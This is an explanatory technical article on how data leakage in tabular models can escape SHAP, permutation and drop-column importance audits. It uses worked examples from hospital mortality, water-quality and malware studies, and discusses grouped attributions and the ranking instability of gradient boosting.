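# Why SHAP and Feature Importance Can Miss Leaked Features in Tabular Models

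## What is a leaked feature, and how should SHAP reveal it?

A tabular model is a program that predicts an outcome for each row of a table from the values in that row. A row might represent a patient, a loan application or a water sample, and its columns hold recorded details such as age, income or chlorine level. Developers train the model on past rows with known outcomes, then use it to predict unknown outcomes for new rows.

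A leaked feature, or leak, is a column containing information about the outcome that would not be available when the model makes a real prediction. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) gives the classic definition: leakage introduces information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) describes a leak as information that entered the training data by accident and would be absent when the model is in use. It compares a leak to a clinical trial in which someone inadvertently learns who received the drug.

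A common way to look for leaks is to rank the columns by how much each contributes to the model's predictions, then read down the list for anything suspicious. A number that measures this contribution is called an attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the best-known method for computing attributions. It gives every column a value for each prediction.

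Diagnosis codes in hospital records can leak the outcome a model is meant to predict. Suppose a hospital wants to predict, on the day a patient arrives, whether the patient will die before going home. Its past records list diagnosis codes for every stay, and it might naturally use them as inputs. However, coders typically enter these codes for billing after the patient has left, and the codes do not show when a doctor made the diagnosis, as *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns. The record of a patient who died may therefore include the code for brain death or for a palliative care encounter. A model trained on such records can easily pick out the deaths, but it is using codes that do not yet exist on the day a patient arrives.

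Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, built this model to see how well it would perform. They took 422,534 admissions to one American hospital, 2.0% of which ended in death, and trained three kinds of model on the diagnosis codes alone, with no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. They also reviewed published studies that used the same database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something within a single admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it.

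### Why a test set does not expose the leak

Practitioners usually test a model on rows held back from training. This can reveal that the model has merely memorised its training rows, but not that it relies on a leak, because the held-back rows come from the same historical table and contain the leaked column too.

Most medical studies report a score called the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Ramadan and colleagues divided the admissions by date and kept patients with admissions in the training data out of the test data. Even with this careful split, the three models reached AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976 on the test rows, better than published models that had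 used far more of the record.

A little notation shows where the safeguard fails. Let $L$ be the leaked column, $X$ the other columns, $Y$ the outcome and $f$ the model. A test set estimates the average of

$$\text{loss}\bigl(f(X, L),\, Y\bigr),$$

where $L$ holds its final value, entered after the event. In real use the column holds a blank or some default value $b$, and what matters is the average of

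$$\text{loss}\bigl(f(X, b),\, Y\bigr).$$

A larger test set estimates the average with $L$ more precisely. It gives no information about the average with $b$.

An AUROC of 0.97 might arouse suspicion, but many leaks produce scores that nobody would question. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) examines models that use a large American health survey to identify people who have had a heart attack. Dozens of studies have reported AUROCs of around 0.89 for this task, which is good but not suspiciously high. One of the usual input columns records an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and another records a chest scan. Both the diagnosis and the scan may well be consequences of the heart attack, but someone has to inspect the columns to notice this.

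### The scores behind the ranking

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are columns and the payoff is a prediction. The calculation starts with no columns revealed, when the model can give only its average prediction. It then reveals the columns one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. That change depends on which columns were revealed earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

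In symbols, let $F$ be the set of all columns and let $v(S)$ be the prediction when only the columns in $S$ are available. The Shapley value of column $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all column orders in which exactly the columns in $S$ come before column $i$. The bracket is the change from adding column $i$ to $S$.

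A hospital model might predict death from only two columns, age and a palliative-care code. With neither column, it gives the average prediction of 0.02. For an 85-year-old patient who has the code, it might predict 0.06 with age alone, 0.40 with the code alone and 0.50 with both. Adding the code first raises the prediction from 0.02 to 0.40, a step of 0.38. Adding it after age raises the prediction from 0.06 to 0.50, a step of 0.44. The two orders have equal weight, so the code's Shapley value is the average of these steps, 0.41. The steps for age are 0.04 and 0.10, which average to 0.07. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, which here is 0.48.

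A real model cannot run with columns missing, so SHAP has to substitute values for them. The rule that supplies $v(S)$ is called the value function, and its two main versions can give different results for a leaked feature. A model with 28 columns also has more than 268 million subsets of columns to consider. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm avoids enumerating these subsets. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

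Shapley values describe one row at a time, and an audit needs one number per column. The usual choice is mean absolute SHAP,

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert\phi_{i,j}\rvert,$$

where $\phi_{i,j}$ is the value of column $j$ in row $i$ and $n$ is the number of rows. Taking absolute values stops a column that raises some predictions and lowers others from cancelling itself out. The familiar SHAP bar chart plots $I_j$, longest bar at the top.

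Other scores rank columns by their effect on the model's accuracy. Permutation importance shuffles one column's values among the rows, so that each patient receives another patient's value, and scores the column by the resulting loss of accuracy. If shuffling the palliative-care code lowers an AUROC from 0.95 to 0.70, the code scores 0.25. Drop-column importance removes the column, trains a new model on the rest, and compares the two models' errors on new data. *High-Dimensional Inference Based on the Leave-One-Covariate-Out LASSO Path* (2020) describes both procedures and uses the statistical term for dropping a column, leave-one-covariate-out. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such scores, notes that dropping columns takes more computation because each column requires training another model, whereas permutation needs only the original one.

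Training a tree model also produces an importance score for each column. A decision tree grows by splitting the rows on a question about one column, such as "does the record include this code?", and the algorithm picks the question that reduces the training error most. A column's split gain is the total reduction from all the splits that use it. Random forests, which average many trees, usually report a variant called Gini importance, named after the measure of error. Gini importance tends to favour columns with many distinct values, whether or not they help predict the outcome.

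LIME explains one prediction by making altered copies of the row, running the original model on them, and fitting a simple model to its predictions. Copies closer to the original row count more in the fit. The simple model's weights are the attributions.

### How a leak audit is supposed to work

A SHAP audit relies on the model depending heavily on any leaked column. Training favours whatever reduces error, and a column that nearly gives away the outcome reduces error more than a legitimate column can. The leaked column should therefore have large attributions and rank near the top of the chart. A person who knows the field can then read its name and realise that it could not have been available at prediction time. If no column looks like a leak to that person, the chart is considered clean.

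Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made this argument when they introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In their example, the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. They argued that this problem would be very hard to find by looking at predictions and raw data, but that an explanation listing the patient number as a reason would reveal it. Such a correlation can arise by accident. Lasko and colleagues describe a team that collects its mostly positive cases from one source and its mostly negative cases from another, then numbers the patients source by source, so that low numbers indicate illness.

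The diagnosis-code models fit the pattern. Ramadan and colleagues ranked the codes by Gini importance in the random forest and by gain in XGBoost, a program that builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Two codes that anyone who has worked on a ward would understand ranked near the top of both lists. The palliative-care code came first in the forest and fourth in XGBoost, and the do-not-resuscitate code came second and first, respectively.

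### Three audits that found something

In *AquaSense-ICS*, Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) audited the first release of their own water-quality monitoring dataset. A random forest had classified its samples into three quality grades with 0.9976 accuracy. But the grades came from a threshold rule over eight columns. The model's inputs included all eight, plus twenty altered copies of four of them, so the forest only had to reconstruct the rule.

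The SHAP ranking over 9,476 test rows gave a sign of the problem. Air temperature ranked first with a mean absolute SHAP of 0.1159, dissolved solids second with 0.0850, and a rescaled copy of the temperature third with 0.0608. When the researchers added each column's copies to its total, temperature accounted for 50.1% of all importance, dissolved solids for 33.0%, gas resistance for 9.4% and humidity for 7.2%, which adds up to 99.7%. Temperature, gas resistance and humidity were measured in the air above the water, yet they accounted for about two thirds of the importance in a model that was supposed to grade the water itself. A reader who knows where the sensors were has good reason to ask how the grades were produced.

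The 99.7% figure is weaker evidence for SHAP than it sounds, because all 28 inputs were leaks or copies of leaks. The remaining 0.3% went to four chlorine and turbidity columns that were also part of the labelling rule, so any attribution method would have given leaks the full 100%. With no legitimate columns in the dataset, the audit couldn't test whether SHAP separates leaks from legitimate features. It did produce a ranking odd enough to make a knowledgeable reader recheck the label. Accuracy would not have prompted that check, even after a partial clean-up. Removing the twenty copies lowered the model's macro-F1, a score that weights the three grades equally, only from 0.9961 to 0.9870.

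*Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* (Grout, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) provides a harder test. The researchers trained models on the records of tens of millions of American patients to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of certain diseases, including hypertension, within three years. The model was a neural network that takes a patient's history as input in the form of a sequence of codes, so it is not strictly tabular, but each code received a SHAP value much as a column would. The researchers added up each code's values over 5,000 patients, which favours codes that are both influential and common, and showed the top of the list to a clinician.

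The list included several blood-pressure drugs. A patient who takes these drugs very probably already has hypertension, so the model would only be predicting that someone will record the diagnosis. The study's design therefore excluded people with a prescription but no diagnosis, though it missed some of them because of alternative spellings, coding errors and drugs not linked to their category. The prescriptions would have been on file at the time of prediction, but they still count as a leak because the model was meant for people who do not yet have the disease, and the signal would be absent among those people. The researchers therefore removed the missed patients from the data and kept the drug columns.

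After retraining, the AUROC on the validation data fell from 0.924 to 0.922. This means that out of a thousand random pairs of one future patient and one healthy person, the model ranked 922 correctly, down from 924. Nobody watching accuracy alone would have noticed a fault of this size, or its repair. Even this small drop is hard to interpret, because the validation data lost its easy cases at the same time. The drop may have been small because few patients were treated, or because other entries in their records gave the model much the same information as the drugs. In the heart-attack survey, the effect was about 25 times as large. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the angina and chest-scan columns, all ten of their models lost between 0.049 and 0.051. A leak's effect on accuracy can evidently be obvious or negligible, and the hypertension audit deserves credit for finding a leak whose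 effect was negligible.

Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, used data on 1,121 children at an Indian hospital, each diagnosed with wheeze, bronchitis, bronchopneumonia or an upper airway infection. Much of each record was free text, so the researchers first replaced the names of the diagnoses, and their variants, with a neutral placeholder. They then trained a random forest and computed mean absolute SHAP on the training rows. The column with the doctor's notes on the respiratory system stood out. It contained phrases such as "wheeze present" and "bronchial breath sounds", which came close to stating the diagnosis, so they dropped it. The influential inputs in the final models were ones a paediatrician would expect, including age, blood oxygen and the number of days of breathing difficulty.

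SHAP supplied only part of that decision. A doctor listens to a child's chest before making a diagnosis, so a note about wheezing might be a legitimate input for a tool that doctors consult after the examination. The same note, with the same bar length on the SHAP chart, is a leak in a tool meant to work without the doctor's conclusions. Although the ranking that followed the decision looked sensible, Shetty and colleagues write that SHAP cannot rule out the influence of proxies, meaning columns that carry some of another column's information, or guarantee that no indirect leak remains.

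### What the successful audits had going for them

The paediatric leak sat in a single column, and the hypertension leak showed up in several drug codes that a clinician could pick out of the list. In the water data all 28 inputs leaked, so the top feature on the chart had to be a leak or a copy of one. Leaks are harder to see when they don't belong to any column, as when duplicate rows land in both the training and the test data, one of the mechanisms that *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares. They can also be harder to see when several columns carry the same leak, because each bar shows only its own column's share. Air temperature still ranked first in the water data even though its copies accounted for almost half of the family's importance, but a weaker leak could have ranked lower.

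The models also used the leaked columns directly, so the credit went to those columns rather than to a proxy. The models used them in enough rows to matter, too. Mean absolute SHAP is an average over rows, so a column that shifts the prediction by 0.40 in one row out of a thousand, and by nothing elsewhere, scores 0.0004. It ranks below a harmless column that shifts every prediction by 0.001.

Some leaked features are easy to spot by name. A clinician would recognise a blood-pressure drug at a glance and have reason to look more closely at "Respiratory System" in a study of respiratory disease. But in the hospital-death models, Ramadan and colleagues found a leaked feature whose name gives little hint of the problem: the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which was seventeenth in the XGBoost ranking. Like the code for brain death, it leaks because it becomes final only after discharge.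 The researchers suspect that clinicians document so slight an injury mainly when the patient is otherwise stable, which would make the code a sign of survival.

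## What happens to a leak's score when several columns carry it?

The same leaked fact often appears in several columns. When a patient dies in hospital, the record may contain a brain-death code, a palliative-care code and a date of death, each of which helps reveal the outcome. Developers also add columns derived from existing ones, such as rescaled values, logarithms or running averages. In the water-quality data, 20 of the 28 inputs were altered copies of four others. A model can depend on such a leak as heavily as if one column carried it, but SHAP divides the credit among the columns, so each bar may be short.

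### Why each of m columns gets 1/m of the credit

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves the central result. The paper covers models that decide whether a program is malicious, where one hidden cause can affect many columns at once. For example, compressing or encrypting a program changes its byte counts, its apparent randomness and its readable text.

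Suppose that $m$ columns $R_1,\dots,R_m$ each completely reveal the hidden fact $Z$, so that $R_j=h_j(Z)$ and different values of $Z$ always produce different values of $R_j$. Any one of these columns then determines $Z$, and therefore all the other columns.

The result applies to observational SHAP, also called conditional SHAP. This version fills in unknown columns with values typical of rows that share the known ones, so its value function is the model's average prediction over those rows:

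$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose for now that the model has no other inputs. When $S$ is empty, $v(S)$ is the average prediction over all rows, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Once $S$ contains any one of the $m$ columns, all the matching rows have the same $Z$ and therefore the same values throughout, so $v(S)$ equals the actual prediction $f(x)$. A second column adds nothing to that. In the Shapley formula for column $j$, every bracket is zero except the one where $S$ is empty. The weight on that bracket is $0!\,(m-1)!/m!=1/m$, which gives

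$$\phi_j=\frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{m}.$$

We get the same answer by considering the orders in which the columns can be added. Only the column that comes first changes the prediction, and each of the $m$ columns comes first in $1/m$ of the orders. The shares are equal regardless of which columns the model uses. Mohseni and colleagues assume that it uses only $R_1$, and the other $m-1$ columns still receive the same share as $R_1$.

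Real models also have legitimate inputs. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove a theorem that extends the result to these models under two conditions. The model must add the leak's effect to the effects of the legitimate columns, with no interaction between them, and the leaked columns must be statistically independent of the legitimate ones. Each leaked column then has the same Shapley value as it would without the legitimate columns, which is $1/m$ of the leak's credit.

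### A leak that falls out of the top three

If one column holds a leak and has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.60, it ranks far above legitimate columns whose best scores are 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. If twelve equivalent columns hold the leak instead, the model's predictions don't change, but the leak's SHAP value in every row divides into twelve equal parts. Each column's mean absolute SHAP is then 0.60/12 = 0.05, so the three legitimate columns rank first to third and the copies fill places four to fifteen.

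A leak can go unnoticed even when fewer than twelve columns carry it. With five columns, each scores 0.12 and none ranks first. With eight, each scores 0.075, and a reader who checks only the top three features won't see the leak.

Leaked columns in a real table would be harder to spot than twelve bars of identical length. Each column has its own gaps and recording errors, so the bars would differ in length and mix with those of legitimate columns. According to the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot*, the chart also shows at most ten bars unless the user asks for more, so in a table with ten legitimate columns above 0.05, none of the copies would appear.

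The total credit is unchanged, since twelve times 0.05 is 0.60. To compute a group's score, an auditor should add the columns' signed SHAP values within each row, take the absolute value of that sum, and then average over the rows. Adding up the bars gives the same answer for exact copies, whose values always have the same sign, but the answer is too high when columns' values have opposite signs. If one column contributes +0.30 to every prediction and another contributes −0.30, their bars add up to 0.60 even though their combined contribution is zero.

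The total can also shift if the leak interacts or overlaps with other columns. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the effect for a model with three columns, one of which duplicates another. Its formulas apply directly to the earlier hospital example, in which the palliative-care code scored 0.41 and age 0.07.

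Add one exact copy of the code. Whichever of the two codes comes first adds 0.38 if age is still unknown and 0.44 if age is already known. Age comes before both codes in only a third of the orders, so their combined score is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.38)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.44)=0.40,$$

or 0.20 each, and age rises to 0.08. With twelve codes, age comes first in one order out of thirteen. The codes' combined score is then about 0.385, which is 0.032 per column, while age scores 0.095. Age alone raises this patient's risk by 0.04 and the code alone raises it by 0.38, yet age now has a bar three times as long as any of the codes.

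The combined score in this example never falls below 0.38, the amount the code adds when it comes first, however many copies there are. If age and the code had overlapped, so that the code added less once age was known, extra copies would have raised the combined score. Either way, the total changes much less than each bar does.

### Other scores can fall faster

Permutation importance can shrink much more quickly than SHAP. Take a linear model in which a leaked column has the coefficient $\beta$. If shuffling turns a value $x$ into $x'$, the prediction moves by $\beta(x'-x)$. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that when least squares supplies the coefficients, the expected rise in total squared error is

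$$2\beta^2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the column's average. The score is therefore proportional to the square of the coefficient.

If the model averages $m$ identical copies, each copy has the coefficient $\beta/m$, and shuffling one of them raises the squared error by only $1/m^2$ as much as it would if a single column carried the leak. Ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, produces exactly this even split. With twelve copies, each scores 1/144 of the original, or about 0.7%, and the twelve scores add up to only a twelfth of it. To recover the full score, an auditor has to shuffle all twelve columns together, so that each row receives another row's complete set.

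Drop-column importance fails even sooner. Hooker and Mentch show that, in a linear model, the squared error rises by approximately

$$\beta^2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2$$

after dropping a column and retraining, where $\delta_i$ is the part of the column's value in row $i$ that the other columns cannot predict. An exact copy leaves nothing to predict, so the cost is zero. One spare copy is enough. This is also why removing all twenty altered copies from the water data hardly lowered the model's score: the originals were still in the table.

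The table below applies these rules to the example, assuming an additive linear model that averages the copies.

| Columns carrying the leak | Mean absolute SHAP of each | Their SHAP total | Error from shuffling one, relative to a single column | Error from dropping one, relative to a single column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 6.3% | 0% |
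| 8 | 0.075 | 0.60 | 1.6% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.7% | 0% |

The columns need not be exact copies. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, work out the permutation importance of $m$ columns that all have the same correlation $c$ with one another and the same covariance $\tau$ with the outcome. If the columns have a variance of 1 and the data follow a joint normal distribution, each column scores

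$$2\left(\frac{\tau}{1-c+mc}\right)^2.$$

Setting $c=1$ gives the $1/m^2$ rule again. With the weaker correlation of 0.5 and $\tau=0.7$, the formula gives 0.44 for each of two columns but 0.001 for each of 62. The researchers found that the formula closely matched actual random forests over this range.

The researchers also give an example in which weaker columns score higher than stronger ones. Two columns have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome and 0.9 with each other, while four independent columns each have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. By the formula, each strong column's score is about 38% of each weaker column's. The random forests in the simulation also ranked the strong pair below the other four. When the researchers removed one of the pair and retrained, the other ranked first.

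Correlated columns can all score near zero even in a dataset without a leak. In *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, a random forest diagnoses breast tumours from strongly correlated measurements with 97% accuracy on test data. Shuffling any single column lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012, and the changes on the test data look like chance. Someone who took these scores at face value would conclude that the model uses none of its columns.

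Using accuracy as the measure probably makes this worse. Gregorutti and colleagues point out that shuffling a column affects a classifier's error rate only when it changes the predicted class. If a model averages twelve copies, shuffling one shifts patients' scores slightly, so most patients will stay on the same side of the cut-off.

Correlation does not always lower a permutation score. In simulations by Hooker and Mentch, random forests and neural networks ranked two strongly correlated columns above three independent columns with the same true effect. Each correlated column had its own effect, unlike columns that record the same fact twice. Shuffling one of them also created combinations of values unlike any in the training data, and the models predicted poorly on those combinations. Permutation scores in flexible models can therefore follow the $1/m^2$ rule, but they don't always.

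### The malware experiment

Mohseni and colleagues also measured how credit is divided in real models. They used EMBER-2018, a public dataset that describes program files by columns such as byte counts, text strings and imported functions. Their two detectors, one built with XGBoost and the other with LightGBM, a similar tree-building program, each reached an AUROC of 0.990. They added exact copies of existing columns and recorded how much attribution the originals lost. None of these columns was a leak, so the experiment did not test whether attribution catches leaks.

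When the researchers added one copy of each of 20 columns, the originals' combined attribution in LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.061. This 49.5% loss is close to the 50% expected if each original and its copy split the attribution evenly. The copies received 2.262. With more copies, up to 100 per group of features, the loss levelled off between 40% and 50%. The researchers explain that LightGBM uses only a few of the identical columns in its splits, so further copies change little.

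XGBoost's results varied widely. The average loss of attribution was 37.9% and the median was 28.9%. Some groups of columns lost more than 80%, others lost little, and in a few settings the original columns gained attribution.

The researchers' account of their results makes sense only if they retrained the models with the copied columns in the table. They report that some copies enter the splits and that XGBoost breaks ties between identical columns unpredictably, but a model trained before the copies existed cannot contain splits on them. However, they call the detectors "fixed", which would normally mean that they trained each model once and changed only the explanation.

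The paper also does not name the version of SHAP behind these figures. If the user supplies background data, the standard tree explainer in the SHAP software library defaults to interventional SHAP, which fills unknown columns with values drawn without regard to the known ones. Otherwise, it follows the branches of the trees and weights each by the number of training rows that went down it. Kumar and colleagues note that the branch-following method gives no credit to columns that the trees do not use, and the same is true of interventional SHAP. With either option, the copies could have received their 2.262 only if the trees had split on them.

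An exact observational calculation would give every copy the same credit as its original, but the copies received almost 10% more. The close match between 49.5% and the predicted 50% is therefore weaker support for the theorem than it appears. The experiment does show that tree-building programs can spread their splits over identical columns, and that the attributions follow the splits. Auditors are likely to meet this effect, since developers normally train a model with the duplicates already in the table. In XGBoost, auditors cannot count on the credit being divided evenly by $m$.

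### Planted leaks that ranked high and escaped the threshold

A test at the software company SAP comes closer to a real audit. In *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, Upendra, Dorais and colleagues (2026) planted leaks in databases and checked whether an attribution method would flag them. Their model needs no training for each new task. It predicts the outcomes of new rows from example rows with known outcomes and related records from linked tables. The examples contained the planted columns but the new rows did not, just as real cases lack a leaked column.

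The researchers scored the columns with Integrated Gradients, not SHAP. This method starts from an input of zeros, moves in small steps towards the real input, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each column. To simplify the calculation, they replaced the last stage of the model with a linear classifier, so the scores did not necessarily reflect what the full model used. They flagged a column if its score was far enough above the scores of similar columns.

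The researchers used five prediction tasks from three databases. In one round, they planted three leaks in the target table, whose rows the model had to classify. In another, they planted twenty leaks, fourteen in that table and six in tables one or two links away.

| Database | Tasks | Flagged out of 3 leaks | Legitimate columns flagged | Flagged out of 20 leaks | Legitimate columns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
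| rel-event | 2 | 3 and 3 | 16 and 16 | 9 and 10 | 14 and 14 |
| rel-trial | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| rel-avito | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With three leaks in the target table, a random leak ranked above a random legitimate column more than 90% of the time on every task (AUROC 0.911 to 1.000). But many leaks still didn't cross the threshold for being flagged, including 15 of the 20 on rel-trial.

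In the rel-trial round with three leaks, the leaks lowered the model's macro-F1 from 0.500 to 0.435. Removing the two flagged leaks left it at 0.434, so judged by that result alone, both columns would have seemed harmless. The third leak had ranked sixth out of 120 columns, just short of the threshold. Performance returned to about its original level only after the researchers removed that column too.

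Upendra and colleagues suggest that the third leak may have been missed because several columns carried a similar signal, so each received only part of the attribution. The share of leaks flagged on rel-trial fell from two thirds to a quarter as the number of leaks rose from three to twenty, which fits this explanation. But the twenty also included noisy, half-empty and distant columns, which carried less information. The flagging rule is another possible cause. It compares each column with the median for its table and data type, so many leaks in one table can make each of them look more normal. A cleaner test would add identical leaks one at a time and keep everything else the same.

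On rel-avito, the planted leaks did not change the model's predictions, so there is no sign that the method missed anything the model was using. We don't need to assume that credit was split between columns to explain this result.

### Scoring the columns as a group

The remedy is to give related columns a single shared score, called a grouped attribution. Jullum and colleagues define it with the usual Shapley formula, but the players are whole groups rather than single columns. All the columns in a group become known together, so credit is not split among them.

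In the example with twelve copies, the group scores 0.60 and returns to the top of the chart. In the hospital model, the palliative-care codes score 0.41 as a group, whether there is one code or twelve, while the twelve separate scores added up to 0.385. Putting 50 columns into five groups also cuts the number of terms in the calculation by a factor of more than ten trillion.

An auditor who already has SHAP values can add them up within each row instead. Jullum and colleagues call this shortcut post-grouping, and they prove that it gives the same result under the two conditions of their earlier theorem, additive effects and independent groups. Outside those conditions the two methods can differ, but the difference may not matter for finding a leak, since a bar of 0.385 is easy to see in a chart where the next one is 0.095.

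*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* shows that observational and interventional scores agree when groups of features are independent of each other, so an auditor need not choose between the two. Real groups are rarely fully independent, so the scores agree only to the extent that the groups are independent.

Similar remedies exist for accuracy-based scores. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of columns together and then retraining. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes removing all the columns that correlate with the one under study before scoring it. No other column would then carry the leak, so shuffling the leaked column would again lower the model's accuracy.

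### Someone has to find the group first

All of this requires knowing which columns belong together. Jullum and colleagues propose grouping columns either by meaning and origin or by statistical dependence. They add that there is "no gold standard" and that it may help to try several groupings.

Grouping columns by origin works well if the documentation is good. An auditor could then put every column from the discharge form into one group. But anyone who knows that twelve columns come from that form already has a reason to remove them from a model that runs on the day of admission.

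Statistical grouping requires less knowledge but can miss related columns. The scikit-learn tutorial clusters columns by rank correlation, which measures whether two columns rise and fall together, and the analyst picks the cut-off by looking at a diagram. Suppose one column records the stage of a disease as 1, 2, 3 or 4, and another records the same stages with the arbitrary codes 2, 4, 1 and 3. Each column fully determines the other, but if the stages are equally common, the columns' rank correlation is exactly zero.

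SHAP's developers recommend a different method that could recognise such a pair. It trains small XGBoost models to predict the outcome from pairs of columns, then measures how far one column can replace the other. The resulting distance runs from 0 (fully redundant) to 1 (independent), and by default the bar chart groups columns whose distance is below 0.5. In the developers' example, which predicts income from census data, it groups only relationship and marital status. The method requires a lot of computation for wide tables, since 500 columns make 124,750 pairs.

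Comparing columns two at a time can also miss a group of three. A patient's length of stay can be calculated from the admission and discharge dates together, but each date alone may be only weakly related to it. A model could get the length of stay from its own column or from the two dates, and a method that compares only pairs might not group the three columns.

Gregorutti and colleagues study a procedure that doesn't require grouping columns. It removes the lowest-ranked column, retrains the model, recomputes the scores and repeats. They aimed to select a small set of useful columns, but the same steps can also reveal a leak whose credit is divided among several columns. In the example, if the remaining copies split the removed copies' credit evenly, each would outrank the legitimate column at 0.08 once seven copies were left, and the one at 0.15 once three were left. The procedure requires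 training a new model for every column removed, and someone has to read the later rankings as well as the first.

Scoring columns as a group can also hide a leak, because, as Jullum and colleagues warn, a group score may disguise the contribution of a single column. Suppose a clustering program groups the palliative-care code with age and cancer diagnoses because they tend to occur in the same patients. The group will get a high score, but a clinician would expect such a group to predict death and may never check which column is responsible.

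## Can retraining change which column gets the credit?

At each split, a boosted-tree program picks the column that reduces the error most, even if another would have done almost as well. If several columns carry nearly the same leak, the program may pick the same one in tree after tree. Versions of SHAP that credit only the columns used in the model's splits then give that column most of the credit. Observational SHAP would still give exact copies equal scores.

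Suppose the hospital's table contains both the palliative-care code and a billing category that nearly always changes when a patient enters palliative care. If the trees split only on the billing category, it might get a mean absolute SHAP of 0.60 while the palliative-care code gets zero. A clinician would have recognised the code as a leak, but may overlook an administrative column even at the top of the chart. Retraining the model with a different random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices, could swap the two scores without changing the accuracy.

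### How one column gets ahead

The XGBoost documentation describes what happens when two columns are perfectly correlated. A random forest grows each tree independently, so about half the trees use one column and half use the other. In boosting, each tree corrects the earlier ones. Once the early trees have learned the leak from one column, the other adds little information, so all the importance ends up on a single column. The documentation says that practice is not always so simple, and that users have to search for the correlated columns themselves.

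Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the column picked first gains a lasting advantage. They simulated groups of five equally important columns with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the top column's share of its group's importance kept growing. When they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat.

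Their algebra does not explain this result, so the evidence for a first-mover advantage comes from the experiments. In their worked example, the outcome depends on column A alone, and column B has a correlation of $\rho$ with A. After one boosting step on A, another step on A reduces the error $1/\rho^2$ times as much as a step on B, or 1.23 times as much when $\rho=0.9$. But A had the same advantage before the first step. If the outcome depends equally on both columns, a step on A makes B the better choice next, and the researchers acknowledge that simple linear boosting would alternate between them. They attribute the concentration in XGBoost to details that the algebra leaves out, such as trees with several levels and random sampling of columns.

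Training a larger model does not fix unstable importance rankings. The researchers measured stability as the average rank correlation between importance rankings from repeated runs, where 1 means the same order every time. With correlated columns ($\rho=0.9$), the best of 30 tuned models scored 0.958, while a single model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938. The large model was also the least stable when the columns were uncorrelated, and it predicted less accurately, so correlation cannot fully explain its instability.

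### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that correlated columns force a choice between three properties that a reader might expect of any importance ranking:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places column A above column B whenever A has the higher importance score in that model.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
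- It is *complete* if it places one column above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for any two columns A and B in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which A scores higher and another in which B does. The researchers call this the Rashomon property. Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two columns higher, say A. Because it is stable, it must rank A higher for every model. But in some model B scores higher, and a ranking faithful to that model must rank B higher, which is a contradiction.

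The result follows mostly from the assumption that models disagree, since a fixed order cannot match models that rank the columns differently. In practice, it matters when this happens. The researchers show that models will disagree if the two columns play symmetric roles in the data, training involves some randomness, the algorithm has no built-in preference for either column, and the scores do not tie exactly.

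Some real models don't meet these conditions. When the researchers turned off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, 50 models with different seeds produced identical rankings. An auditor who retrains such a model with a new seed and gets the same chart has learned nothing about whether the ranking is stable. Changing the training rows brings back the disagreement. With the seed fixed, 50 models trained on different 80% samples of a breast-cancer dataset had 45 unstable pairs of columns.

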